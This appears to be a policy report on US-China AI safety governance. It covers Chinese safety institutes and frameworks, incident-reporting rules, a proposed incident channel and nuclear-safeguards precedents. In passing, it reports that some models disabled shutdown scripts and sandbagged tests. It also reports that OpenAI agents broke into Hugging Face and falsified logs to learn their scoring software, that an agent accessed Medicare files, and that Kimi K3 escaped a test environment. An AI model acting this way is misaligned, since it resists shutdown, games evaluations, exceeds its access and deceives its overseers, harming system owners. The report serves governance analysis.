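The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that first appeared around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two institutes connected to Tsinghua University, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. The network leaves testing to its members and cannot order a company to submit a model.

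The Shanghai laboratory probably comes closest to what a bilateral agreement would need. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and self-replication. The laboratory's researchers tested a range of recent models against it and judged that none had crossed a red line.

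The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has the advantage of being led by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has also served on a UN advisory body on AI. He has led the institute since it opened in February 2025. Asia Society's analysts will treat his inclusion in the Chinese delegation as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a more awkward choice, because the US government put it on an export blacklist in 2025.

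None of these institutes appears to work as closely with companies as CAISI does with American ones, or to have a channel to the police for secret tests. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

### What the Safety Governance Framework says

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, showed that officials had begun to take these dangers seriously. TC260 and CNCERT/CC published it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. It warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material out of training data. It also covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and the loss of control over a system that makes an unexpected leap in intelligence,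 then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. It advises that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said the framework would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer think it was aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers, partly because the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. If so, it is better evidence of what officials believe, since they had less reason to write it for foreign approval.

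Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the start of cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). This version treats loss of control much less as a future problem. One passage cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, or deliberately did badly when they detected a test. It adds that some models broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that humans may not be able to foresee how fast or in what direction.

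The Chinese vocabulary is less settled than the frameworks suggest. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" (*shikong*) in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese, *shikong* can describe either a machine that malfunctions or one that people can no longer direct. An American official who heard that an agent was "out of control" would need to know which of these the speaker meant.

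### New rules in 2026

China has started to regulate AI agents, which can take actions for users over many steps. In May, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, CNA reports. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. On 4 November, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a voluntary pact to monitor agents and cut them off when they behave abnormally (Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026)).

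These rules direct developers to be careful, but they don't show the government which models are dangerous. Export policy may come closer to doing that. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI systems that are highly successful at running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves, unless they were already public. Companies would need a licence to export other frontier models, defined as models that have at least two trillion parameters, were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or rank in the top ten of a leaderboard. Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry cited the danger of autonomous malware aimed at civilian infrastructure.

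If the ministries adopt the draft, they will need an evaluator to test whether models can escape or copy themselves, so that they can enforce the ban. China has not had this kind of evaluator so far. The draft's computation threshold is the same as the one in California's law, so officials in the two countries may soon be keeping lists of roughly the same models.

Like the American order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, the controls govern what leaves the country and would not stop a company from running a dangerous model at home. They may also be mild. The draft promises "automatic" licences for open-source releases, and Colville thinks the priority is to monitor releases rather than obstruct them, though he adds that the ministries would gain the means to delay or block one. A source told Reuters that the controls could be approved before the end of 2026.

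By 4 December Beijing had apparently not announced an official evaluator for frontier models.

### Reporting an incident

China is ahead of the United States in requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents. The CAC issued its reporting rules in September 2025, and they took effect that November, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the department responsible for them. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office, and everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial CAC. Those offices must pass the more serious cases to the national CAC, within 30 minutes for critical infrastructure and an hour for the rest. The national CAC should therefore learn of a serious incident within five hours of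 its discovery, or an hour and a half for critical infrastructure. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Operators must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

The rules come with guidelines that sort incidents into four levels. The table gives the main thresholds for the top three, taken from Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. An incident reaches a level if it exceeds any one of that level's thresholds.

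| Measure of harm | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Loss of its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| People without water, power or similar services | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

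The lowest level, "general", covers smaller incidents. Latham & Watkins' lawyers believe operators must report even these. However, the text requires reports only for the top three levels, and Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) also interprets it that way.

In the earlier example, an American AI agent stops a Chinese port from booking ships for an hour. The incident would be "relatively major" if the authorities had classed the port's system as critical infrastructure and booking as one of its main functions. The port would then have to tell its supervising department and the police within an hour. The rules would apply even though an AI agent was responsible, because they cover harm from both software faults and attacks. But the department would not have to alert the national CAC, because that duty begins with "major" incidents. The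 officials who talk to Washington might not hear about it until the next day.

In the reverse case, a Chinese company's agent stops an American port. The rules define an incident as harm to networks or data that damages "the country, society, and economy", which presumably means China's. If the developer's own systems still worked, it would probably not have to report the incident, even though this is the case in which Washington would most need a report.

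China's incident-reporting rules also leave out near misses. In August 2026 researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. A similar escape inside a Chinese laboratory would harm no network, so the rules would not apply. Separate data regulations give companies 24 hours to report defects that threaten national security. These regulations might cover an agent already on sale, though they were not written with escaped agents in mind. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, as JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026) describes. The amended law commits the state to monitoring AI risks but gives developers no specific duty to report them.

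The rules are still a good foundation. They reduce penalties for operators that took precautions and reported on time, which gives companies some reason to report incidents. Their levels also measure an event's effects, as the two governments' common severity scale should. The risk grades in the Safety Governance Framework would be harder to use for that scale because they depend on how intelligent a system is and how widely people use it.

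### What Chinese experts want

Many Chinese experts would welcome a modest arrangement. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. She proposed exchanges on safety evaluation, talks about terminology, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Together, these come very close to the minimal institution. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia.

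Chinese analysts disagree about how far the two governments should lead. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign-policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could move the world towards effective rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai replied, in effect, that AI governance must not become a closed club and has to include developing countries. She also insisted on reciprocity, writing that China would exchange incident reports and test methods but would not let itself be "folded passively" into reviews that the United States had defined alone.

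Chinese officials and state media have sounded more suspicious. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September for slower development of frontier AI, China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote the same month that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

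### The dispute over access

A minister who believes American models threaten his country's power stations will want someone to examine those models. Chinese researchers who ask for access to the systems they assess have a good technical reason, because an outsider who can only type questions into a model often can't tell whether it is unable to do something or has been trained to refuse. If models also hide their abilities during tests, a risk described in the latest framework, evaluators need even more access.

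American suspicion of such requests is reasonable too. The White House already accuses Chinese actors of copying American models, and deeper access would make copying easier. If American officials gave Chinese testers a version of Mythos without its safeguards, they could hardly be sure that the testers would use it only for tests.

But each country has made the same complaint about the other's inspections, and neither government trusts the other to hold its technology briefly and return it unchanged and uncopied. American rules of January 2026 require certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), this has raised Chinese fears that someone will tamper with the chips or install a back door.

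Access is also unequal. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models and examine them for as long as it likes, while Chinese institutes can only query the leading American ones, and only where the companies allow it. Demands for equal access would fail, and China could respond by publishing fewer models. A common test method would avoid the problem, since each side would run it at home. The two sides could first try it together on a Chinese open-weight model, which both already have. This would show whether both teams got similar results from the same method, though it would not prove that either side reported honestly about its secret models.

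### The smallest change

Washington needs a Chinese office it can call for that exchange and for incident alerts. The smallest change that would provide one is a directive from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, naming CNCERT/CC as the duty office for serious AI incidents. The centre already works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which receives cybersecurity reports, and it helped write the Safety Governance Framework. American officials would find a computer emergency centre easier to deal with than an intelligence service.

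The office would need three things. The first is for developers to report harm that their systems caused abroad and escapes that did no damage, which the CAC could require by amending its 2025 rules. The second is the right to call on one institute, perhaps the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for urgent tests of a company's model. The third is permission to answer American questions within hours, without first consulting every ministry. The security ministries would probably object to the second and third, and only the party commission could overrule them. Asia Society's analysts hope the dialogue itself will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few empowered members of CnAISDA, and appointing one institute would be a start.

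This would be easier than the American reform, which needs Congress, but it would have flaws. The CAC's head is a propaganda official, and his first instinct after an embarrassing accident might be to suppress the news. The office would not cover the military, whose systems would need a separate channel. It also would have no power to stop a company from training a dangerous model in private, though the CAC could keep that model from the Chinese public.

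Washington could fairly easily test whether the appointment meant anything. CAISI could choose an open-weight Chinese model it had already examined, ask the new office how much help the model gives with biological weapons, and compare the answer with its own results.

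## A channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the part of the US-China discussions that a wider body could most easily take over. It needs a duty office in each capital, a standard message form and a rule for when to send a message. A third government could later adopt all of these without negotiating over chips or models. Washington and Beijing promised a channel in September 2026, but as of 4 December neither had announced that it was open. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

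### A proposal for a standing dialogue

Godek and Elmgren (2026), in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In it, officials would:

- agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and each country's rules;
- set procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
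- consult after an incident and review what happened.

Each government would appoint representatives to oversee a coordinating group that runs the forum, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level talks the two countries held from 2009 to 2016. Subgroups with their own lead agencies would bring in technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone colliding with a ship, would go to existing defence channels. Godek and Elmgren want the governments to introduce all this in phases. Definitions and routine exchanges would be a sensible first phase.

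This forum would cover three of the minimal institution's four functions. It would lack the fourth, a common test for whether models help people make weapons of mass destruction, but officials who met regularly could start work on one.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier post by Elmgren and Koh from the same think tank, describes the notification procedure in more detail. They would limit the channel to technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models, misuse by non-state groups and unintended effects across borders. Officials would not use it to argue about blame, and would deal with clear attacks by the other state elsewhere. They propose three tiers of use, drawing on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that separates the ongoing exchange of useful information from formal reports triggered by specific events.

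Elmgren and Koh also want the channel to be voluntary, which is a serious weakness. If China had no duty to report, American officials could infer nothing from its silence. With a duty to report, even an unenforceable one, failing to disclose an incident would be a breach. Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels, and that risk is greater if the United States asks for a duty to report. A reasonable compromise is to require both governments to report a short list of events and leave everything else to their judgement.

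Elmgren and Koh describe one option in which the State Department would run the US end of the channel, with technical support from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would lead with similar support from the CAC, the internet regulator, or the CAC could lead. Treasury, which leads the talks now, has better access to the president, but State has decades of experience running a notification office.

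### Earlier channels

That experience comes from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, one of several arrangements that Washington and Moscow made to avoid an unintended war. The table compares the main precedents.

| Agreement | What the parties promised | Who carries it out | How others joined | How it has lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow-Washington link, 1963 | To keep a direct line open between leaders | Duty operators in both capitals | Other pairs of states set up their own lines | Both governments kept it and replaced the equipment |
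| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Not to obstruct or simulate attacks on each other's ships, and to discuss incidents | The two navies | Britain, West Germany, France and others made similar agreements with Moscow | The navies kept meeting through most Cold War crises |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | To warn states that a radioactive release might affect | National authorities and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Open to all states from the start | In force since October 1986 |
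| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | To exchange notices about missiles and, later, treaty data | The US State Department and the Russian Defence Ministry | The American office now exchanges notices with more than 50 governments | Some Russian notices stopped in 2023 |
| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | To hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | The two countries' defence officials | No other state joined | Meetings stopped after December 2021 and resumed in 2024 |

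The 1963 link was a response to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The link used teleprinters, and operators sent test messages every hour so that they would notice quickly if it failed. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. An incident channel would carry the same kind of message, a fact about one side that the other might misread.

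The 1972 agreement worked well partly because the admirals who met each year also commanded the ships. They could judge whether a captain had behaved dangerously and then order him to stop. This supports Asia Society's theory that agreements last when the same institution has both expertise and authority. Neither government has such an institution for AI, because private companies run most of the agents.

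The convention adopted after the Chernobyl accident is the best guide to setting a threshold for reporting AI incidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. By September, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others when a release may cross its borders and affect another country's safety. The duty depends on the possible effect abroad, so a state doesn't have to establish the cause before giving notice. However, the convention does not cover near misses that could never have spread radiation across a border, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

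Staff at the 1987 centres handle routine notices every week, such as warnings of missile test launches, so an urgent message would arrive on a system that people already use. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped the notices the treaty required but said it would still announce launches of long-range missiles under a separate 1988 agreement. An AI channel should likewise have its own legal text, so that it doesn't lapse when a government leaves a larger agreement.

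None of these agreements provided for inspectors. Each relied on outsiders who could notice a violation, such as a captain watching another ship or the Swedish workers with their radiation monitors. With AI, the victim might notice a violation in its server logs, though an AI agent can alter them.

### Unanswered calls

Godek and Elmgren chose the 1998 maritime agreement as their model and argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Communication has been less reliable in emergencies. On 1 April 2001, three years after the agreement, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. War on the Rocks reports that China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, and Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing-Washington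 hotline went unanswered. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days.

China's defence ministry was just as hard to reach in 2022 and 2023. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues. The maritime talks did not resume until officials met in Honolulu, VOV World reports. The defence telephone link between the two militaries also went unused during the visit, and again in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, although neither government had formally suspended it. Even when relations are good, a call requires 48 hours' notice.

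Beijing probably had different reasons for its silence at different times. In 2001 officials may not have dared to speak until the leadership had settled on an account of the collision. In 2022 Beijing stayed silent as a punishment. Some Chinese officials have also worried that a dependable hotline would make American forces bolder about operating near China's coast.

A standing order that let a technical office answer factual questions would fix only the first of these three problems. Elmgren and Koh suggest civilian hosts because military channels may be more exposed to political shocks. Civilian hosts would help only a little, since Beijing also suspended civilian talks on climate change and drug control in August 2022. Keeping the notices separate from the meetings would help more. A government that wanted to show its anger could then cancel a meeting of the coordinating group while its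 duty office kept answering.

### A worked example

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Suppose the timeline were the same, but the agent had opened files on the server of a Chinese provincial health insurer.

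The first delay would come at detection, because the insurer would have to notice one unusual visitor among its ordinary traffic. Even if it did, it might not report the leak, because Chinese rules do not require a report when a leak affects fewer than a million people and no service goes down. So the case would probably wait for OpenAI, as it did in Australia, and at least 44 days would pass before the company knew.

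OpenAI would then have to decide whom to tell. No federal law would specifically require it to tell anyone, and California's law might not either. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the California law's triggers require confirmed harm, and that the only current exception is a model deceiving its developer. OpenAI does not offer its services in China and has no regulator there to call. Its lawyers would probably worry about exposing staff to a Chinese prosecution. In Australia, the company took 10 to 40 days to tell the government after it found out. With China, it might tell only the US government, or nobody.

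If Washington did hear, an official would have to decide whether to pass the news on. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in September that the two governments notify each other of incidents serious enough to be national security events. An American official might decide that a few health records did not meet that threshold, but a Chinese security official who found American software inside a government database would probably disagree. The case could also stall between Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department, because no public text names the person who decides.

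The next problem would be sending the notice, because no channel is known to be open. The American embassy could deliver a letter to China's Foreign Ministry, which would then have to find someone able to understand it. Governments sometimes fail to pass notices on to the people who need them. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a research rocket, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews, and their alarm led President Boris Yeltsin to activate his nuclear briefcase.

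To reply usefully, Chinese technicians would need to know which server to examine and when the agent entered it. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so the evidence should still exist on 10 September, but the insurer could lawfully delete it from 18 December. The technicians would then have questions that only OpenAI could answer, such as whether the agent copied the files or left anything behind, but OpenAI would have no duty to answer them. No one would have the job of reviewing the case afterwards, so the same delays could happen again.

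A perfect channel between governments would not have saved most of the 84 days, because OpenAI did not know about the event for at least half of them. Better monitoring inside the companies would save more time than a faster channel. But Beijing would not learn of an incident any sooner if the company had no one to report it to.

The same problems would arise in the other direction. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh. But Chinese developers have no clear duty to report harm that their systems cause only abroad. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated channels for developers to inform the authorities quickly.

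### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face came to light much faster. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face noticed within days because hundreds of agents were involved and it has engineers who watch for intruders.

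Even so, OpenAI took nine days to discover the attack, and both companies are American. If the target had been a Chinese cloud provider, Chinese investigators would have spent those days looking at an attack from American systems. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports, and to an investigator this would look like the work of a professional intelligence service. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the software scoring their exercise worked, a motive few investigators would have guessed.

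The two cases show that a channel needs to carry both notices and questions. In the Medicare case, the developer knew first and had to send a notice. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew first, and a foreign victim would have had to ask American officials whether a US system was responsible. Proposals for the channel concentrate on notices, but questions may be more urgent, because the government asking one already believes it may be under attack. American officials could not have answered before 20 July, since OpenAI itself did not know. But within an hour they could have confirmed that they had received the question and were asking the leading developers to check their systems. That would give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating, even though it would not prove innocence.

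Chinese specialists have drawn a similar lesson in a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre, which cites the break-in as a reason for sustained communication between the US and China.

### Which incidents to report

Specialists disagree about how serious an event must be before one government tells the other. Technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Elmgren and Koh say an incident must endanger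 life or property in a way that demands an urgent, large-scale response.

The table applies these triggers to four events, as if each had involved both countries. The entries are judgements because none of the triggers has an official text.

| Trigger | Agent opens health files | Hugging Face break-in | Accidental attack shuts a hospital | Agent escapes a test but harms nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
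| Unauthorized access (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it stays in the laboratory |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Danger that needs a large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| National security event (US proposal) | Unclear | Perhaps | Probably | Unclear |

Only Triolo's trigger clearly covers the two real events of 2026, but it would also produce by far the most notices. Agents visit enormous numbers of websites, and a duty office that received a warning about every cracked password would soon stop reading the warnings carefully. Chan's trigger would avoid that overload, but the channel might go unused for months, and a notice would arrive only after somebody had been hurt.

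Gomez and colleagues built a procedure that uses eight criteria to sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that deserve a lower-level alert, and those that need no international response. Three kinds of event are escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a developer losing control of its system. The idea of escalating before harm occurs comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

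They then tried the procedure on ten incidents. It escalated an AI-assisted espionage campaign immediately and gave a lower-level alert for an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the harm was small but could have been severe. It also discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which is close to the kind of event an international body would most want reported. Ten cases are too few to show how often such a procedure would fail, but the ricin result is a good reason to test any threshold on past events before relying on it.

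American and Chinese officials could report incidents to each other at three speeds, depending on severity. A duty officer would phone within an hour if an event might look like an attack on critical infrastructure, and would also warn the leaders' offices if it involved nuclear command. Unauthorized entry into a government system would require written notice within a day. AI escapes and smaller break-ins could go into a monthly list, with related events grouped together, as European financial regulators already require for computer failures that share a cause. The list would also give the staff a reason to talk every month.

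The two governments could practice on incidents that are already public. Each would write the notice it would have sent, the Americans about the Hugging Face incident and the Chinese about Kimi K3, the Chinese model that got past the barriers of a British test environment. Officials would then learn, without a crisis, whether the two drafts differed widely in what they revealed. Specialists told VOA that even an initial exchange about recent incidents would show that both governments were serious about the channel.

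### Admissions, secrets and false alarms

A government that sends a notice admits that something from its territory caused harm. Beijing could publish an American notice as proof of recklessness, and a Chinese company could use it to demand compensation. Air safety investigators handle this problem through a no-blame principle, and the channel's founding text could also state that sending a notice does not mean accepting legal responsibility. This would protect a government from lawsuits better than from bad publicity. A government that published notices to embarrass the other side would probably stop receiving them.

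The fear of giving away intelligence is harder to remove. A useful notice about a break-in would identify the software flaw that the agent exploited, so the victim could fix it. But the other government's hackers could exploit the same flaw elsewhere. American officials would be especially wary because China's 2021 rules require companies to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and many American analysts believe China's security services see these reports. Even asking a question can reveal what a government has detected. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

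A first notice could leave most of this out. The victim mainly needs to know which systems the agent entered, when, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. If the developer tells the software's maker about the flaw at the same time, the maker can release a fix for everyone, and neither government has to give the other the details.

A government that receives a notice may not believe it. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial exercise between American and Chinese experts in which neither side would believe the other's claim that a death caused by AI was an accident. ChinaTalk draws a related warning from 2015, when the two governments promised not to hack each other to steal commercial secrets for competitive advantage. Whether a hack broke that promise depended on its intent, and neither government trusted the other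 to judge that.

A notice that arrives before the victim has detected anything is much more believable than an explanation given after an accusation, because a government that meant to attack would be unlikely to warn its victim. Early notice still isn't proof, since an attacker might admit to a small intrusion to hide a larger one. A record of accurate notices about minor events would also make later ones more believable, which is another argument for the monthly list.

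A duty officer who has an hour to call will sometimes name the wrong company or mistake a crime for an accident. The details could follow later, as they do under China's cybersecurity rules. The channel could mark every first notice as provisional, with any correction due within a day or two.

The channel works best for models that companies run on their own computers. Open-weight models limit it in a way that no procedure can fix. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American port, the developer has no logs and Beijing may know less than Washington. Beijing could sound evasive if it said so.

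### How other governments could connect

The Medicare breach happened in Australia, so a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped the Australians. Agents that move across the internet will often end up in third countries, so other governments have a direct interest in receiving notices, whether or not they have AI companies.

They could connect in two ways, both with precedents. Washington could exchange notices with one government after another, as the State Department's nuclear office came to do. This would suit the Trump administration. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue but says it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But under this arrangement, each country would depend on an American or Chinese official choosing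 to pass on a warning.

Alternatively, governments could send notices to a small permanent staff, which would forward them to any country at risk, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. China might like this better because it prefers to work through the United Nations. At a UN session on AI governance, Costa Rica proposed, as a modest first step, agreeing on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the UN's AI dialogue in 2027.

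Either route would be easier if the first two governments published their message form and severity scale. Australia could then require the same form from developers whose agents enter its systems, without needing anyone's invitation.

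## Nuclear safeguards: from US-Soviet talks to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which are checks meant to keep nuclear material in peaceful use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls them the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. The agency was founded in July 1957, but its inspectors could not check all the nuclear material in West Germany until 1977. Anyone who proposes the agency as a model for a small AI body has to account for that twenty-year delay.

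### The Baruch Plan

The first American plan would have created an agency with far more power than the IAEA ever received. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to a new UN commission that an International Atomic Development Authority should own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security. It would have owned all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). It would also have licensed and inspected the remaining nuclear work. An American committee had concluded three months earlier that inspectors could not adequately police plants that national governments ran. Baruch added that the authority should be able to punish violators, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment.

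Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls. Each order suited the side that proposed it. Moscow would have given up its bomb programme under Baruch's plan while Washington still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan required Washington to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Moscow was doing.

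Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Moscow objected to losing its veto, and Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, doubts that Stalin or many other rulers would ever have handed so much power to an international body. Stalin also wanted his own bomb and had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables between the two men, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and knew that President Truman wouldn't either. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, American officials never considered concessions on the overall proposal, because they relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops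 in Europe.

The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it with its veto in the Security Council. In June 1947 Moscow offered a system of reports and inspections much like the one that most countries accepted two decades later, except that it would have covered the two great powers as well. Washington and its allies rejected it as inadequate. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the commission had given up.

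### Two negotiating groups

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments would deposit uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) with an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped the deposits would gradually shrink the American and Soviet arsenals. He said the scheme was attractive partly because it could start without a worldwide inspection system that everyone accepted.

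In March 1954 the Americans sent an outline to the Soviet ambassador, followed by five similar memoranda. The Soviets were dismissive. Molotov warned that the scheme would spread bomb material around the world. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, doubted this, and an adviser had to explain to him that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did.

On 1 May the United States told the Soviet Union that it would go ahead regardless. In early 1955 it began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Belgium, and later Portugal. These eight countries meant to found the agency first and invite others afterwards. But in July the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks, and in February 1956 the group grew to twelve when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined. The twelve countries finished the statute in eight weeks and kept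 most of the earlier draft. In October, 81 states approved the statute, and it took effect in July 1957, after 26 had ratified it.

After the US-Soviet talks failed, the United States went ahead with friendly countries, and the Soviet Union joined once there was a text to negotiate. The IAEA therefore did not grow out of a bilateral agreement. Stalin's death had made Soviet participation easier, and his successors may also have disliked the idea of an agency they could not influence. If the SI Dialogue stalls, an AI body could start this way too, provided that its first members leave the rival something to gain by negotiating. In 1956, India, another newcomer to the IAEA negotiations, devised the formula for sharing out seats on the agency's governing board, and the Soviet Union secured a rule that sent questions of international security to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

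The final conference added a clause, proposed by Thailand apparently at American prompting, that let any state ask the agency to inspect that state's own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would invite inspectors. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement could include a similar clause letting other governments ask for tests of their own companies' models, even if nobody expected to use it soon.

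### Very little to inspect

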